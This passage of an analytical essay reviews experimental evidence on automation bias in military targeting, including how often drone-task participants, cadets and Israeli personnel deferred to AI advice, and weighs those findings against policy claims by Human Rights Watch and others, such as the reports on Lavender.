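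Participants' accuracy does not explain why they deferred to the AI more often in some experiments than in others. Survey respondents were right in only 53% of practice rounds, so they had little accuracy to lose by deferring, but they deferred less often than drone participants, who were right 65% to 72% of the time. Confidence may matter more. Drone participants were unsure on average, and they reversed the answers they were least sure of. The Australian trainees felt sure of their decisions and mostly ignored the AI.

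No experiment has isolated the effect of feeling uncertain on how often people reverse their decisions. The Australian researchers came closest when they blurred their footage, but the trainees who saw the blurred clips were more confident than those who saw the clear ones. Researchers could test this properly by randomly varying how long people see the image, confirming that shorter viewing makes them less sure, and then counting reversals.

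Three of the four military samples resisted the AI more than the drone study's civilians did. The fourth, the cadets choosing between soldiers and civilians, changed their choices about half the time. Military training may explain the greater resistance, but each military sample also did a different task from the drone participants. Only the West Point comparison gave both groups the same task, and its cadets were also better at the task, perhaps more attentive, and tested three years later. Nobody has given the drone task to soldiers, although Holbrook and colleagues recommend trying samples with military, police or emergency experience.

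The only direct evidence on expected civilian harm is that the Israeli participants preferred human sources more strongly when they expected high collateral damage. The drone study seems to contradict this, since its participants deferred to the robot even with civilian lives at stake.

The two studies had different stakes, though. Drone participants had no safe answer, because either mistake led to civilian deaths. Israeli participants who doubted the intelligence could refuse the strike and spare the civilians nearby. Expected harm may therefore make people less willing to strike on the advice of a source they trust less, without making them less willing to accept a machine's advice to hold fire. Drone participants gave up "enemy" answers more readily, which is consistent with this explanation.

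None of these studies compared a decision about killing with a harmless version of the same task, so it is unknown whether having lives at stake changes how much people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn suggest adding a non-military scenario to make this comparison.

Researchers have isolated the effect of the adviser's identity much better, because they assigned it at random. It made little or no difference to how people identified aircraft and no clear difference to the cadets' moral choices. It did make a difference to whether people approved strikes, which is the decision closest to real targeting.

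### What changes in a real operation

Militaries would have little use for an AI that guessed at random. A more accurate system gives operators good reason to defer to it and may also make them less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People may therefore follow a real system more often than they followed the AI in the experiments, but lose less accuracy by doing so.

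Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time and reverses 60% of disputed answers, without being able to tell which ones are wrong. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the operator's, the results are as follows.

| AI's accuracy | Operator alone | Operator after advice | AI's mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 36 of 50 |
| 90% | 70% | 82% | 7 of 10 |

The same habit lowers the operator's accuracy by 12 percentage points with the random adviser and raises it by 12 with the good one. In both cases about seven in ten of the AI's mistakes get through, so the operator is an equally poor safeguard. Of every ten mistakes the good AI makes, the operator makes the same mistake in three and abandons a correct answer in about four more.

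The accuracy of real targeting systems is in doubt. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that militaries are fielding AI faster than they can test it, and that simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways it will fail. Holbrook and colleagues point out that accuracy is also hard to judge from past strikes if a military assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

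Operators also work with a system for much longer than ten or twelve rounds. What they learn about the system depends on whether they find out when it was wrong. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments on tasks such as spotting faulty factory goods, where participants typically learn the right answer after each decision. In such experiments, people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones.

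Deference should therefore rise with a good record and fall after a visible failure. Many of the Australian trainees stopped relying on the labels after the first mistake they noticed. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a failure increased distrust even of a normally very reliable system. But operators learn much less from long experience when nobody can establish who was in the building. They may come to trust a system because it agrees with them, as Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers did when they received no feedback.

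Several people usually review a strike, which should catch more mistakes if they judge independently. If three reviewers, judging independently, would each let through 70% of the AI's mistakes, about 34% would get past all three. If the second and third follow the first, 70% would still get through.

The little evidence available is discouraging. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce the number of wrong instructions people followed. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns that when responsibility is shared, nobody feels the judgement is theirs, but it does not measure this effect.

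Reviewers may not know that a machine was involved. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior Israeli commanders did not say how the intelligence had been derived. Israeli participants were cautious towards AI, but that caution would not help an officer who is not told that the intelligence came from it.

Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, which no one in a targeting cell has to do. If committing to an answer first makes people harder to sway, these experiments understate deference. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust in AI, although the task was planning healthy meals. The Israeli and Australian participants gave no first answer, yet they showed the least sign of deference. This is only weak evidence against the idea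 that answering first reduces deference, because their tasks differed from the others in many other ways.

A recommendation can also narrow what people consider. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on a crowded screen. Even a commander who rejects that building may never look properly at the others. The experiments could not detect this influence because the researchers had already chosen what each participant would judge.

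Time pressure is another difference. Georgia Tech (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Many people share that work, so an individual decision may take much longer. Horowitz and Kahn expect time pressure to increase automation bias and regard this as well established by earlier research. The drone study did not test this effect, since participants could take as long as they liked. People under pressure do not always defer to the machine, though. The crew of the Vincennes overrode a machine's correct identification.

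Operators in a war may also want to strike. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security lists characteristics associated with higher approval rates in the Israeli experiments, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics. A vengeful officer might accept a target from an AI but would have accepted it from anyone. In an approval rate, this would look like deference to the AI. The aircraft task would not capture this motive because its friends and enemies are invented.

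### Automation bias in the policy debate

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states should train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures to detect and correct this bias. Kahn and colleagues observe that such efforts emphasise automation bias more than algorithm aversion, although aversion can do just as much harm.

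Humanitarian and advocacy groups make stronger claims. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, partly because "automation bias leads users to defer to machine-generated outputs". Its notes to that passage cite legal and policy writing, not behavioural experiments. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues more cautiously that AI outputs can encourage deference by seeming authoritative.

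Shereshevsky objects that such claims often lack evidence, and warns that the assumption "risks becoming conventional wisdom" before anyone knows whether it is true. Shereshevsky does not claim that military AI is safe, but wants researchers to find out which conditions make people rely on AI more or less, so that rules can address how people actually make decisions.

The experiments support Human Rights Watch's statement as a description of what can happen, but not of what always happens. In the laboratory, participants in the drone task gave up about half of the right answers that the robot disputed. West Point cadets, however, probably kept about nine in ten of the right answers that the AI disputed in the easier rounds, and Israeli personnel were warier of the AI than of human officers. People identifying aircraft deferred to a human analyst about as readily as to the AI, so replacing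 the AI with an equally inaccurate analyst would have left most of their errors in place.

There is better support for a related claim by Human Rights Watch, that a system's unreliability may be invisible to its user, who then cannot apply the law properly. Participants in the drone study could not check the robot's answers and thought highly of it, while the Australian trainees could check the labels and many lost trust in them. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that an operator's scepticism depends heavily on having something to check the machine against.

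Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that automation bias, short decision windows and the speed of machines "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". The claim is about people "on the loop", who watch a system and can intervene, though it does not need their approval to act. None of these experiments put anyone in that position. In the drone task, rubber-stamping would have meant accepting nearly every recommendation, but even the online participants kept their own decision in a third of disagreements. However, they were not working at a machine's pace, so the result does not refute the claim. The experimental evidence does not establish that rubber-stamping happens "systematically", though the claim could still be true.

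Lavender is a common example in these arguments. Opinio Juris and Human Rights Watch both cite the reports of 20-second reviews. According to the reports Human Rights Watch relies on, officers often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew the system was sometimes wrong. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected how confident commanders had decided they needed to be in a target.

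On either account, the approvals may not be the kind of error that the experiments measured. Participants in the drone experiments misjudged how good the robot was, but an officer who knows a system's error rate and approves a target because the rules permit it has not misjudged the system. Someone more senior had already decided how many mistakes to tolerate.

Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the result to the organisation, rather than to the operator's bias, if standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest studying such cases in experiments with teams. Training operators to be more sceptical, as the Political Declaration recommends, would do little if their orders were to approve.
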